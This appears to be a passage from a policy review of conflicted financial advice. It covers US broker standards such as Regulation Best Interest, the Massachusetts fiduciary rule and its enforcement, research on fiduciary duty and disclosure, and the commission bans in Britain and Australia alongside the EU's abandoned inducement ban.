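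The two rules differ most over what counts as a conflict. The SEC's definition covers any interest that might bias a broker's recommendation, including a commission. The model's definition of a "material conflict of interest" expressly excludes both cash and non-cash pay. An insurance agent must describe how the insurer pays them and, if the buyer asks, estimate the amount. But the agent need not treat a large commission on one annuity as a conflict to avoid or reduce. The model also creates no fiduciary relationship and no private right to sue.

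By the spring of 2024, more than 40 states had adopted the revision. Dodd-Frank gave them a reason to act, because indexed annuities' exemption from SEC regulation depends partly on states updating their rules within five years of each change to the commissioners' model. A broker and an insurance agent can therefore both tell a saver that they must act in the saver's best interest, but only the broker has to treat the commission as a conflict.

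### How Massachusetts made brokers fiduciaries

State courts in California, Missouri, South Dakota and South Carolina had already imposed fiduciary duties on brokers. By September 2019, New Jersey, Nevada, Massachusetts and New York were also working on fiduciary requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Roper warned that Nevada's plan would leave out insurance agents.

SIFMA had asked the SEC to say that federal law preempted, or overrode, state standards. The SEC declined and left the question to the courts. Its chair, Jay Clayton, nevertheless warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would raise costs and limit choice. Jackson thought state rules might fix flaws in the SEC's rule.

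William Galvin, the Massachusetts official who regulates securities, proposed a fiduciary rule days after the SEC's vote and adopted it in March 2020. The rule applies when a broker gives investment advice, and Galvin said it added no new continuing duties. Its duty of loyalty is much stricter than the SEC's. Brokers must make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts, eliminate those they cannot avoid and reduce those they cannot eliminate. They must give advice "without regard to" the interests of anyone but the customer, and disclosing a conflict is not enough. The rule covers brokers serving Massachusetts customers even if the firm is elsewhere or makes the recommendation online (Brumme 2024, *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*).

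Galvin then brought a case accusing the online broker Robinhood of encouraging inexperienced customers to make risky trades. Robinhood denied giving any recommendations and sued to have the rule struck down. A trial judge agreed that Galvin had exceeded his authority. In 2023 the state's highest court reversed that decision in *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (published by FindLaw).

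The court's reasoning was almost the reverse of the Fifth Circuit's on three points:

- **The statute.** The Labor Department had to fit its rule within the word "fiduciary", which the Fifth Circuit read in light of the common law. The Massachusetts statute bans "unethical or dishonest conduct or practices" and lets the secretary define terms. The court considered the open wording an invitation to fill in the details.
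- **Changes in the market.** The Fifth Circuit was suspicious of a new reading after forty years. The Massachusetts court thought a new rule reasonable because brokers had themselves moved into advice and changed how they earned money.
- **The common law.** In Massachusetts, a broker who merely carries out a customer's orders generally owes no broad fiduciary duty. Robinhood argued that the rule unlawfully abolished this principle. The court answered that a regulation can protect investors beyond the common law while leaving the older law in place.

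Robinhood also argued that the state rule conflicted with Regulation Best Interest, because the SEC had deliberately chosen a lower standard to preserve access to advice. The court held that the SEC's rule set a minimum. It relied on a 2011 Supreme Court case about a federal rule that let carmakers choose between two types of seat belt, partly to save money. The Supreme Court had held that this concern about cost did not prevent states from requiring the safer type. The SEC had said only that it wanted to preserve access "to the extent possible", and had refused to say that its rule displaced state law.

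The difference in statutes explains much of the result, but the choice of court probably mattered too. Business groups chose to challenge the Labor Department in Texas. Robinhood was contesting a state official's power under state law, so the state's own judges had the final say, and they gave the official considerable deference. Galvin also remained in office and kept defending the rule, whereas the Labor Department twice came under new leadership and gave up.

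### Enforcement since 2020

FINRA has brought most of the cases under Regulation Best Interest. Its officials counted 21 in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Cases Keep Increasing* (2026). The 2025 cases involved 19 firms and 32 individuals. FINRA's total disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), so Regulation Best Interest cases rose from about 7% of the total to about 10%.

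The SEC was slower. In its first case, in June 2022, it accused Western International Securities of failures including inadequate compliance procedures. The firm said it believed it had followed the rule and the guidance then available, according to PLANADVISER's *Broker Dealer Charged First SEC Reg BI Case*. Two years later the law firm Gibson Dunn still thought the SEC "seemed content" to leave enforcement to FINRA. The SEC fined six firms in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Firms That Paid Reg BI Fines to SEC in 2024*. In 2025 it brought at least three cases over L Bonds, risky, hard-to-sell bonds whose issuer went bankrupt in 2022, according to the National Law Review.

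Many of the charges concern conduct that regulators could often have pursued under the suitability standard. William Thompson, a vice president of enforcement at FINRA, named excessive trading as one of the "bread and butter" issues. The new rule makes excessive trading easier to prove, because regulators no longer have to show that the broker controlled the account. Other cases involve unsuitable products, missing procedures and late disclosure forms. These are easier to prove than a claim that a broker chose a reasonable product over a better one because it paid the broker more. That kind of claim would test what "best interest" adds.

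Penalties have been modest. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 47 FINRA cases in 2025, rather than 44, with fines totaling $4.3 million, or about $91,000 a case. One of the SEC's L Bond cases ended with a $50,000 penalty and the return of about $62,000 in gains and interest.

The SEC's May 2026 settlement with David Lerner Associates, a Long Island brokerage, shows how small a settlement can be compared with what the conduct cost customers. The firm's brokers recommended at least 253 times that customers sell mutual fund shares they had held for less than a year and buy similar shares from another fund company. Each switch triggered a new upfront charge, and customers paid about $230,000 extra. The firm agreed to pay $201,600, of which only $60,000 was a penalty, according to InvestmentNews' *David Lerner Associates botches Reg BI compliance, SEC claims*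 (2026). The SEC also found that the firm had lacked adequate procedures from 2020 until April 2026, nearly the whole time the rule had been in force. The firm said the problems were in the past.

FINRA was still concentrating on the rule in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026). Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that Brian Rubin, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, expects states to make up for slower federal enforcement. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* that enforcement actions against brokers rose 66% that fiscal year, but links the rise to Ponzi schemes and digital asset fraud, which were illegal long before Regulation Best Interest.

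## Did stricter standards help savers or cut off advice?

Two studies of annuity sales found that savers bought better products where brokers owed a fiduciary duty, or expected to owe one soon. Firms withdrew products and services while preparing for the 2016 rule, and people with small accounts were the most likely to lose them. Researchers know much less about how those people invested afterwards, or how Regulation Best Interest has affected customers' returns.

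### What advisers recommend when their pay depends on it

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained visitors to pose as clients of US financial advisers. Each visitor presented a randomly assigned portfolio. Some held only their employer's stock, a mistake an adviser could earn fees by correcting. Others moved their money into whichever funds had recently done well, which is a poor strategy for the client but generates fees for the adviser. Some already had a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, and a comparison group had bank certificates of deposit and wanted higher returns.

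Advisers corrected visitors' mistakes when they could earn money by doing so. They encouraged visitors who chased past returns and tried to move index fund owners into actively managed funds with higher fees. Because the portfolios were randomly assigned, they explain the differences in advice better than the visitors' personalities do, which is good evidence that pay affected the advice. But the researchers did not compare advisers under different legal standards, so the experiment cannot show whether a fiduciary duty would have changed the advice.

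Sales data show a similar pattern. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive variable annuities, and *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews several studies with similar findings for mutual funds. In these studies, funds sold through brokers earned less than funds sold directly to the public, even after researchers added back the fees that pay for distribution. Funds that paid brokers higher commissions attracted more money and then performed worse.

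It is therefore well established that commissions influence recommendations. It is harder to estimate how much this costs savers, because that depends on what they would have done without the advice.

### The $17 billion estimate

In February 2015, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that conflicted advice cost savers about $17 billion a year. It concluded from academic studies, mostly of broker-sold mutual funds, that conflicted advice lowered returns by about one percentage point a year, and applied that loss to roughly $1.7 trillion of IRA money in products that generally paid the people who sold them. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from the behavioral research group ideas42, repeats both the total and the one-point loss as findings of "extensive academic research", but the council extrapolated the total from those studies rather than measuring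 it from savers' accounts.

The $200,000 rollover example also used a one-percentage-point difference in cost, which added up to about $89,000 over 20 years. If the true figure were half a point, the national total would fall to $8.5 billion.

The fund industry disputed the one-point figure. The Investment Company Institute argued that the White House had taken results about particular kinds of broker-sold funds, partly from data going back to the 1990s, and applied them to a much wider range of products. Robert Litan and Hal Singer, in a 2015 study paid for by the fund manager Capital Group, objected that the estimate ignored the value of advice. Without a broker to calm them, they argued, some savers would panic and sell when markets fell, which could cost as much as $80 billion in a single downturn.

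Litan and Singer's dollar figure depends on assumptions about a future crash, but their general objection has support from researchers whom the industry did not pay. Reuter and Schoar argue that advice should be compared with how the client would otherwise have invested, which may be much worse than an index fund. They cite a study by Reuter and John Chalmers of a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities, where employees could choose a provider that offered meetings with brokers. Broker clients tended to be younger and lower paid than other members, so Chalmers and Reuter compared them with similar people who had not used a broker. Many of those people had left their money in the plan's default, a money market fund that holds very safe short-term debt. The broker clients paid higher fees but had far more exposure to the stock market, which usually earns much more over a working life.

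Later the plan offered new members target date funds, which hold a mix of stocks and bonds and become less risky as retirement approaches. The brokers' portfolios carried similar risk to these funds but earned significantly less after fees. Brokers had added value mainly because the plan's default was so poor.

This weakens the industry's objection in the case of rollovers. A saver with money in a workplace plan already has an alternative, and target date funds have become the most common default in such plans since 2006. Many of these savers would have a reasonable portfolio if they did nothing. The objection is stronger for someone with $20,000 in a savings account who would never buy a stock fund unless a broker suggested it.

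*Retirement Investments* (2024), a newer report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, compared mutual funds from 2018 to 2021. It found that funds that paid financial professionals whose clients invested in them had lower average returns, even before fees. It estimated that the difference could reach tens of thousands of dollars by retirement for someone who held actively managed US stock funds throughout a career. The Investment Company Institute replied that the gap disappeared when funds were compared at the same level of risk.

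Even if ICI is right, its result covers returns before fees. A client who pays extra fees for a fund that performs no better still ends up with less, unless the broker's advice is worth the difference. The dispute is mainly about whether brokers' clients also get worse funds.

The Labor Department estimated that its 2016 rule would produce mutual fund gains of about $3.5 billion a year, a fifth of the $17 billion in losses the White House had estimated.

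### What fiduciary duty did to annuity sales

To learn whether a stricter standard helps, researchers need to compare similar savers whose brokers are under different rules. State law makes this possible because courts in some states hold brokers to a common-law fiduciary duty and courts in others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some time after purchase. It compares counties near state borders, where savers and local economies are likely to be similar, using records of individual sales from a large financial company that operates in all fifty states.

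Fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. If the saver in the rollover example gained that much on the 1.2% product, the $200,000 would grow at 4.05% a year instead of 3.8%. After 20 years it would reach about $442,000, roughly $21,000 more. The gain is valuable, but it is less than a quarter of the $89,000 the saver lost by leaving the plan.

There were also 16% fewer brokerage firms of the kind the duty affected. The duty could have caused this in two ways. If it mainly adds fixed costs, such as compliance staff and insurance, it drives out firms that cannot spread those costs over enough customers, whether their advice is good or bad. If it mainly makes bad advice more expensive to give, by exposing firms to lawsuits over it, the firms that stay have a reason to improve. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found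 evidence of both. When they simulated duties stricter than any state in the data had imposed, the quality of advice kept rising.

The number of annuity sales did not differ between the two groups of states, according to an earlier version of the study that Reuter and Schoar summarize. Some firms left, but customers apparently found others. This is the best available evidence against the claim that fiduciary duty cuts off advice. However, it covers only one product, and annuity buyers already have savings to invest.

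Egan and colleagues found that national sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% when the Labor Department moved to make brokers fiduciaries, and that buyers' choices became more sensitive to cost. Reuter and Schoar report that the market share of fixed indexed annuities rose from 27% to 47% over the same period, which helped raise risk-adjusted returns sharply. They also report that investors were better off overall.

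The rule applied across the whole country, so this study has no unaffected neighboring areas like those that make the border comparison persuasive. Insurers may have changed their products for other reasons during those years, but a general fall in demand for annuities would not by itself explain why sales moved away from the expensive ones. Firms changed what they sold even though the rule never fully took effect, because they expected to become liable. The study therefore measures how firms prepared for the rule and cannot show what years under it would have done.

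Both studies attribute part of the gain to buyers moving into fixed indexed annuities, which the SEC tried to regulate in 2008. Estimates of their value to a saver depend on how researchers price the guaranteed minimum. Most of the direct US evidence that fiduciary duty raises returns therefore comes from one family of complicated products, and may not apply to ordinary mutual funds, where most retirement money is.

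A fiduciary duty also protects clients less when enforcement is weak. In 2012, oversight of most mid-size investment advisers moved from the SEC to the states, while the advisers' legal duty stayed the same. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, whose work Reuter and Schoar review, found that complaints against these firms rose by 30% to 40% of the average rate, compared with firms that the SEC continued to oversee. Complaints about fiduciary violations drove the increase, which was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources.

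Enforcement is weaker still for IRAs. IRS officials told GAO that the agency relies on fiduciaries to report their own prohibited transactions and pay the tax. The IRS also acts on cases that the Labor Department refers to it, but the department cannot audit IRAs, so it generally has none to refer. Savers have never had an actively enforced federal fiduciary standard for IRA advice, and the effects of one are unknown.

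### Did small savers lose their advisers?

The department's central estimate of the 2016 rule's cost was $16.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.6 billion a year. The industry's warning about small savers depends less on that total than on the cost per account. A firm that charges 1% a year earns $250 from a $25,000 account and $5,000 from a $500,000 one, but it must document its advice to both customers in much the same way. If that work costs $200 per customer, the small account is barely worth keeping.

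Some firms changed their business in response to the fiduciary rule. Merrill Lynch announced in October 2016 that it would stop offering new commission-based IRAs, while its rival Morgan Stanley decided to keep them. Merrill resumed offering them after the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule in 2018. Some exits that people blamed on the rule also had other causes. MetLife was already planning to separate much of its US retail business when it agreed to sell its US adviser network to MassMutual in February 2016, before the final rule appeared.

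GAO gathered accounts of these changes from 15 industry associations. Investment advisers, who were already fiduciaries and mostly charged fees, had little to change. Brokers and insurers cut commissions or made them more uniform, and five of their six associations said members had restricted the products they recommended. Five of the 12 associations that discussed changes in products and services said some professionals had reduced services for smaller accounts. One said potential liability had made small accounts too expensive to serve, even for a rollover. Another said firms had told customers, often those with small balances, that they would have to close their accounts.

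Three industry surveys from 2017 tried to put numbers on this:

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Roundtable | 600 financial professionals | 63% had limited clients' choice of products, or probably or definitely would |
| SIFMA | 21 of its member firms | Brokers offered retirement savers fewer products, including fewer mutual funds |
| American Bankers Association | 57 of about 250 banks asked | 30% had dropped or reduced retirement products or services, mostly affecting customers with $25,000 or less |

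The surveys match what the associations said, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. GAO could not treat any of them as representative. The 63% in the first survey combines changes professionals had made with changes they only expected to make, and the rule was gone before some of the expected changes were due. SIFMA was suing the Labor Department when it commissioned its survey, and Deloitte, the consulting firm that ran it, did not check the firms' answers.

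Opponents of the rule most often quoted a figure from Deloitte's report, that 10.2 million accounts had lost some or all access to brokerage advice. Those customers could still get advice if their firms moved them to an account with an annual fee or to an automated service.

Moving to a traditional investment adviser was harder for people with little money. In a 2021 industry survey cited by GAO, about half of the respondents who answered the question said their firm required a minimum balance, and the median minimum was $500,000. The organizers invited about 70,500 people, but professionals at only 244 firms replied, so the exact figure is unreliable. There is also no earlier year to compare with, so the survey can't show whether the 2016 rule raised minimums. It does suggest that a saver with $25,000 whose broker drops the account can't count on an adviser to take it.

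Advice through employers became more common over the same period. Among 401(k) plans that answered an industry survey, the share offering investment advice rose from 36% in 2016 to 46% in 2021. The fund company Vanguard reported that the share of its plans offering managed accounts, in which a professional invests on the worker's behalf, rose from 30% in 2017 to 41% in 2021. Advice at work did not permanently shrink, but the later figures come from after the rule ended, so they can't rule out temporary harm. One association told GAO that cautious employers had cut back investment education and call centers under the rule.

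State comparisons are again a better test than the industry's surveys. In 2012, Michael Finke and Thomas Langdon surveyed brokers in states with and without a strict fiduciary duty and found no significant difference in how many lower-income clients they served. The answers were self-reported, and the brokers already knew their common-law duties, which may cost less to follow than a new federal contract. Still, the survey and the unchanged volume of annuity sales make a collapse in advice for small savers look unlikely.

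The claim that stricter standards cut off advice is therefore partly right. Some firms stopped serving some small accounts, or served them with fewer products, which is plausible given the economics of a $25,000 account. The evidence does not show that most small savers lost advice, or that those who did were worse off. GAO did not try to measure either, and Labor Department officials told it that some savers might be better off without the products that brokers had stopped recommending. Reuter and Schoar call for more research on what households do after they lose an adviser. A study that followed the customers of the firms that cut back in 2016 and 2017 would settle much of the argument.

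It would also have to account for what firms did after the court vacated the rule. Some reversed their changes, while others kept them because they expected the Labor Department to try again or because the same policies helped them comply with Regulation Best Interest.

### Has Regulation Best Interest changed the advice?

The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state securities regulators, produced the best-known outside assessment of Regulation Best Interest. Its members examined brokerages before and after the rule took effect in June 2020. They found that firms had increased their offerings of "complex, costly and risky products" by 11%, and that 65% did not discuss cheaper or less risky options when recommending them, according to InvestmentNews' *State regulators*. NASAA's president, Melanie Senter Lubin, concluded that most firms were "operating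 in the same manner as they were under the suitability rule".

Brokerages and promoters of alternative investments rejected that conclusion, as InvestmentNews' *Brokerages, alts advocates dispute state regulators' Reg BI assessment* (2021) describes. The 11% figure is weak evidence against the rule, because a firm can offer a complex product and recommend it only to the few customers it suits. The 65% figure is stronger evidence, because brokers are supposed to consider reasonable alternatives, and it is hard to see how a customer benefits if the broker never mentions a cheaper one. But the examinations covered the rule's early period, and they counted firms' practices without measuring what customers earned or paid.

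Greenwald Research (2025) surveyed nine large companies, which together employ 60,000 financial professionals and serve 13 million investors, about the policies they had adopted since 2015. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group for annuity sellers that had opposed the 2016 rule, published the results. The companies reported many new policies and procedures. This is useful evidence that firms took the rule seriously enough to spend money on it, but it cannot show whether savers got better recommendations, because it comes from only nine companies describing their own procedures.

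The effect of Regulation Best Interest on customers' returns would be hard to measure. The rule took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers can't compare neighboring states with and without it. Firms had also already made many of the relevant changes for the Labor Department's rule. And because the rule took effect in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, when markets were volatile, a simple comparison of returns before and after that date would mostly measure changes in the stock market.

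### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Both the SEC's rule for brokers and the fiduciary duty of investment advisers depend heavily on disclosure, although FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* says brokers cannot satisfy the rule "through disclosure alone". Disclosure is supposed to help because a client who knows about a conflict will allow for it. But an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure can leave the people being advised worse off.

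Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In half of the cases where advisers gained from a high guess, the guesser learned of the adviser's incentive before hearing the advice.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew the guesser would be told about the conflict suggested about $24. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, further from the truth, and they earned less money. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they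 say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

Further experiments by the same three researchers in 2011 found similar effects, but other work shows that the result depends on the setting:

- Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would seem like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.
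- Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) ran a related experiment in which disclosure neither helped nor hurt.
- Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers refuse the conflicted payment. More of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

These were mostly short encounters between strangers with a few dollars at stake. A real broker may have a reputation to protect and can be fined for misleading a customer, which should discourage the exaggeration seen with the coin jar. But a guess about coins is much easier to correct than a recommendation about an annuity, because the person hearing it knows which way the adviser is biased and roughly what a jar of coins might be worth.

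Savers also have to find the disclosure and understand it. GAO read the brochures and summaries of 20 investment advisory firms and counted 2,330 references to conflicts of interest. An individual client could not tell from these documents which conflicts applied to them or how much money was involved. Federal agencies encourage savers to ask about conflicts, so GAO staff posed as retirement savers and called 75 financial professionals. They did not always get helpful information, even though, unlike most savers, they knew exactly what they wanted to find out.

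## What happened in countries that banned commissions?

Britain and Australia stopped investment advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose products they recommend, Britain at the end of 2012 and Australia from July 2013. Both bans are still in force despite heavy lobbying. Investment products became cheaper in Britain, and advice remained available, though most people in both countries still get none. The European Union considered a ban but dropped it, and in November 2026 the European Parliament rejected the weaker rules that remained.

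Regulation Best Interest and the Advisers Act mainly impose duties of conduct, which regulate the advice but allow conflicted pay. A ban on conflicted pay removes the incentive, and a regulator can check a firm's accounts for forbidden payments without judging any recommendation. ERISA bans conflicted pay but exempts sellers who meet conditions on their conduct.

### Britain's ban

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, began its Retail Distribution Review in 2006, after scandals over badly sold pensions and mortgage-linked investments. Under the final rules, published in March 2010, an adviser who recommends a retail investment must agree a fee with the client and may not take commission from the provider. The provider can still deduct the fee from the client's investment and pass it to the adviser, but it can't set the amount. Advisers also had to pass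 harder exams.

The FSA could ban commissions without new legislation because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 already let it make rules to protect consumers. Its powers covered brokers, advisers and insurers. It also regulated advice to move a workplace pension into a personal one, the nearest British equivalent of a rollover.

Advisers' trade bodies objected to the exams and warned that small firms would close. In July 2011 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended a year's delay, but it had no power to impose one, and the FSA refused. A new Conservative-led coalition had taken office in May 2010, after the FSA published the rules but before they took effect, and it let them stand. A court challenge also looked unpromising, because in April 2011 the banks' trade association lost a case against the FSA over compensation for badly sold loan insurance.

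The ban had gaps. Commissions continued on mortgages and on life insurance with no investment element, and advisers could keep collecting yearly "trail" commissions on many products they had sold before 2013. At first, the rules also covered only sales made with advice. Online investment platforms kept receiving payments from fund managers until April 2014, when the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), banned those payments for new business.

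### What it did to prices and access

Before the ban, a typical actively managed fund in Britain charged 1.5% a year and passed about half of that to the adviser and the platform. Managers then introduced versions without these payments, commonly at about 0.75%. A 2014 review that the FCA commissioned from the consultancy Europe Economics found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Sales had moved away from the products that used to pay advisers the most, which suggests that commissions had been influencing recommendations.

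Clients now had to pay for advice separately. By 2020 advisers charged on average about 2.4% of the money invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year after that. Fund and platform charges brought the yearly total to about 1.9%, or £1,900 on £100,000, which is not clearly less than clients paid under the old system. People who chose their own funds or wanted advice only once gained most, because they no longer paid for a continuing service through the product's charges.

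Percentage fees also gave advisers a reason to keep clients on ongoing advice whether or not they needed it. King reports in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering' and homes in on ongoing advice* that 90% of clients received ongoing advice. The FCA found that firms' prices clustered around the same points, which suggests they were not competing hard on price.

The FCA's 2020 evaluation found about 4% more advisers than the 35,000 it counted in 2012, according to Investment Executive. Using 2012 as the baseline makes the result look better, because FSA figures showed about 40,000 advisers at the end of 2011 and about 31,000 a year later. The harder exams took effect with the ban, so nobody can say how many advisers left because of the commission ban. Some banks also withdrew from the mass market. Lloyds, for instance, stopped giving investment advice to customers with less than £100,000.

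About 8% of British adults, or 4.1 million people, had received financial advice in 2020, up from 6% in 2017, according to Financial Reporter's *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*. Satisfaction with advice rose from 48% to 56%. These figures cover advice on investments and pensions, not mortgages or insurance (FCA, 2020). The share of adults getting advice was growing several years into the ban, but the data start too late to show whether the ban reduced it at first.

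At least nine in ten adults were still going without advice. Advice on £20,000 would bring in £480 at the average initial rate and £160 a year afterwards, which may not cover an adviser's time. The Treasury and the FCA had begun a joint review of affordability and access in 2015, described in the FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review (FAMR)*. The latest reform, targeted support, began in April 2026. It lets firms suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those holding large sums in cash, without fully assessing each person. Britain has tried to make help cheaper to provide without bringing back commissions.

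### Australia's duty and ban

Australia's reform followed the 2009 collapse of Storm Financial, an advice firm that had encouraged clients to borrow against their homes to invest in shares. A parliamentary inquiry that year recommended a fiduciary duty for advisers and consultation on ending payments to them from product makers. Parliament passed the Future of Financial Advice laws in 2012. They require advisers to act in the client's best interests and to put those interests first when interests conflict. They also ban "conflicted remuneration", meaning any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice. One national regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), enforces both the duty and the ban across securities, insurance and retirement savings.

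The big banks, which owned many of the largest adviser networks, joined the planners' associations in fighting the laws. The Labor government delayed compulsory compliance by a year, to July 2013. It also required clients to renew ongoing fee agreements every two years instead of every year. Most life insurance commissions stayed legal, and firms could keep receiving commissions under many existing arrangements.

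A conservative coalition won Australia's September 2013 election and weakened the laws by regulation from July 2014. But the Senate disallowed the regulations that November, after Jacqui Lambie and Ricky Muir, senators from minor parties, withdrew their support for them. Australian ministers could not end a statute by ceasing to defend it in court, as a new US administration could with the Labor Department's rules.

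Australia's ban exempted commissions under existing arrangements until January 2021. Parliament ended the exemption after Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who led a royal commission into misconduct in finance, recommended doing so in February 2019. Hayne also wanted to phase out the commissions that lenders pay mortgage brokers. Brokers campaigned against this, arguing that customers would not pay them directly and that the big banks would gain. The government let brokers keep their commissions but required them to act in their customers' best interests.

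### Does a duty work while the payment continues?

Because Australia exempted life insurance from its commission ban, ASIC could compare advisers who had similar legal duties but were paid in different ways. In 2014 it reviewed 202 files of life insurance advice. Where the adviser earned a large initial commission, 45% of the files fell short of the legal standard. Where commissions were spread more evenly or the adviser was paid in another way, 7% did. Less careful advisers may have preferred large initial commissions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a duty is much harder to enforce when the seller has a strong reason to break it. Australia later reduced the maximum initial commission in stages, to 60% of the first year's premium from 2020.

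A ban has a different weakness, because a company that owns both the adviser and the product can still profit when the adviser recommends that product, without paying a commission. In 2018 ASIC examined Australia's five largest banking and financial services groups. Other companies' products made up 79% of the lists their advisers could recommend from, but 68% of the money went into the groups' own products. Only a conduct duty, the duty to act in the customer's best interests, covered this conflict. ASIC sampled files in which advisers had moved customers into their group's own retirement products, and in 75% of them the adviser had not shown that they met this duty.

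The ban also did not stop firms from charging for advice they never gave. The royal commission heard that clients had paid yearly fees for such advice. Large institutions paid or offered more than A$4 billion in compensation for these fees and for poor advice.

Australia had about 28,000 advisers at the end of 2018 and fewer than 16,000 five years later. The decline began more than five years after the ban on commissions, so the ban is unlikely to be the main cause. New education requirements, rising compliance costs and banks leaving the advice business fit the timing better. The median fee rose from about A$2,500 in 2018 to about A$3,500 in 2021. In a survey ASIC published in 2019, 12% of people had received personal advice in the past year.

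Michelle Levy, a lawyer who reviewed the rules for the government in 2022, attributed much of the access problem to how the law regulated advice. Advisers produced long documents to prove they had followed the steps in the best interests duty. Levy proposed a simpler duty to give good advice and wanted banks, insurers and retirement funds to offer more basic help, but she recommended keeping the general ban on conflicted pay. A 2024 law simplified some of the paperwork on fees, and the government later proposed a new class of adviser for simple questions.

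### How the European Union gave up its ban

EU law calls these payments inducements. It already forbids them for advisers who call themselves independent and for firms that manage clients' portfolios, but allows most other sellers to take them under certain conditions. The Netherlands has had a wider national ban since 2013. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, found in a study that products with inducements cost about 35% more on average than those without. It also concluded that a full ban would be the most effective way to remove the conflict of interest, according to International Adviser.

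Mairead McGuinness, the EU commissioner for financial services, argued for a ban on commissions in December 2022. Within weeks Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, had written to object that a ban would reduce advice "in cases where it is mostly needed" (Huw Jones, *Germany Joins Opposition to EU Ban on Commission-Based Financial Products*, Reuters, 2023). Banks and insurers made the same argument. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), a statistical study later published by the German fund industry association BVI, found that bans had no effect on portfolio returns and reduced private investment in funds. But few countries have bans, and those that do also differ from the rest in pensions and taxes, so the effect of a ban is hard to isolate.

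By April 2023 the Commission had dropped plans for a full ban. McGuinness (2023), in *Speech by Commissioner McGuinness at Eurofi High-Level Seminar*, called it potentially "too disruptive at this stage", but insisted that more transparency would not be enough. Valdis Dombrovskis, a more senior commissioner, said fees might be too expensive for people investing small amounts, according to Investment Officer. The Commission proposed to ban inducements only on "execution-only" sales, in which the customer gets no advice. This was the easiest part to defend because these sales include no advice for a commission to fund.

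The European Parliament removed even that ban in 2024 (Andrew, *European Parliament votes to remove ban on inducements*), and so did the Council, which represents the member states' governments (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The two agreed a common text in December 2025, and Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, listed its "key advocacy wins" in *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025). Germany, France and others still wanted more and set eight conditions, including further changes on inducements (Mitra, *Member states split over EU retail strategy*, 2026). Negotiators adjusted the wording to win over a group large enough to block the deal (MLex, *Draft EU retail deal changes cover inducements, value for money, document shows*, 2026).

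Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary from June, sets out the final terms of the directive:

- **Inducements** stayed legal if they brought the client a tangible benefit and did not depend on reaching a sales target. Firms had to show them separately when disclosing costs.
- **National bans** on inducements were allowed for securities only in "exceptional cases" that a country could justify by particular risks in its own market. Countries had more freedom over insurance-based investments.
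- **Value for money** required firms to compare a product's cost and performance with those of similar products. If a product did much worse, the firm had to justify it, improve it or stop selling it.
- **Best interest** meant recommending the most cost-efficient suitable product, unless the firm could show that a dearer one offered the client greater benefits.
- **A review** of inducements was due after five years and could lead to new legislation.

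The best interest term was weaker than it looked. Criscione reports in *The Ris directive ultimately restricts states from placing bans on incentives* that the preference for cost-efficient products appeared only in a recital, part of the introductory text that explains a directive. A lawyer quoted there called the limit on national bans the industry's "real political victory". That probably overstates the change, because existing EU securities law already limits stricter national rules in nearly the same words.

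Parliament was expected to approve the directive as a formality, but rejected it by 300 votes to 286 on November 12, 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reports that most of the opposition came from the Left, Greens and Social Democrats, joined by parts of the other groups. René Repasi, a Social Democrat, complained of information overload and the lack of a commission ban. Markus Ferber, a conservative, objected to another layer of regulation.

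The fund industry's European association had asked members to vote no, and Mulder (2026), in the public affairs newsletter *EU Friday*, credits it with securing "another decade of kickbacks". But the association's campaign may not fully explain the result, since some of those who rejected the directive wanted it to be stricter. The investors' group BETTER FINANCE thought even the diluted version would improve on the existing law.

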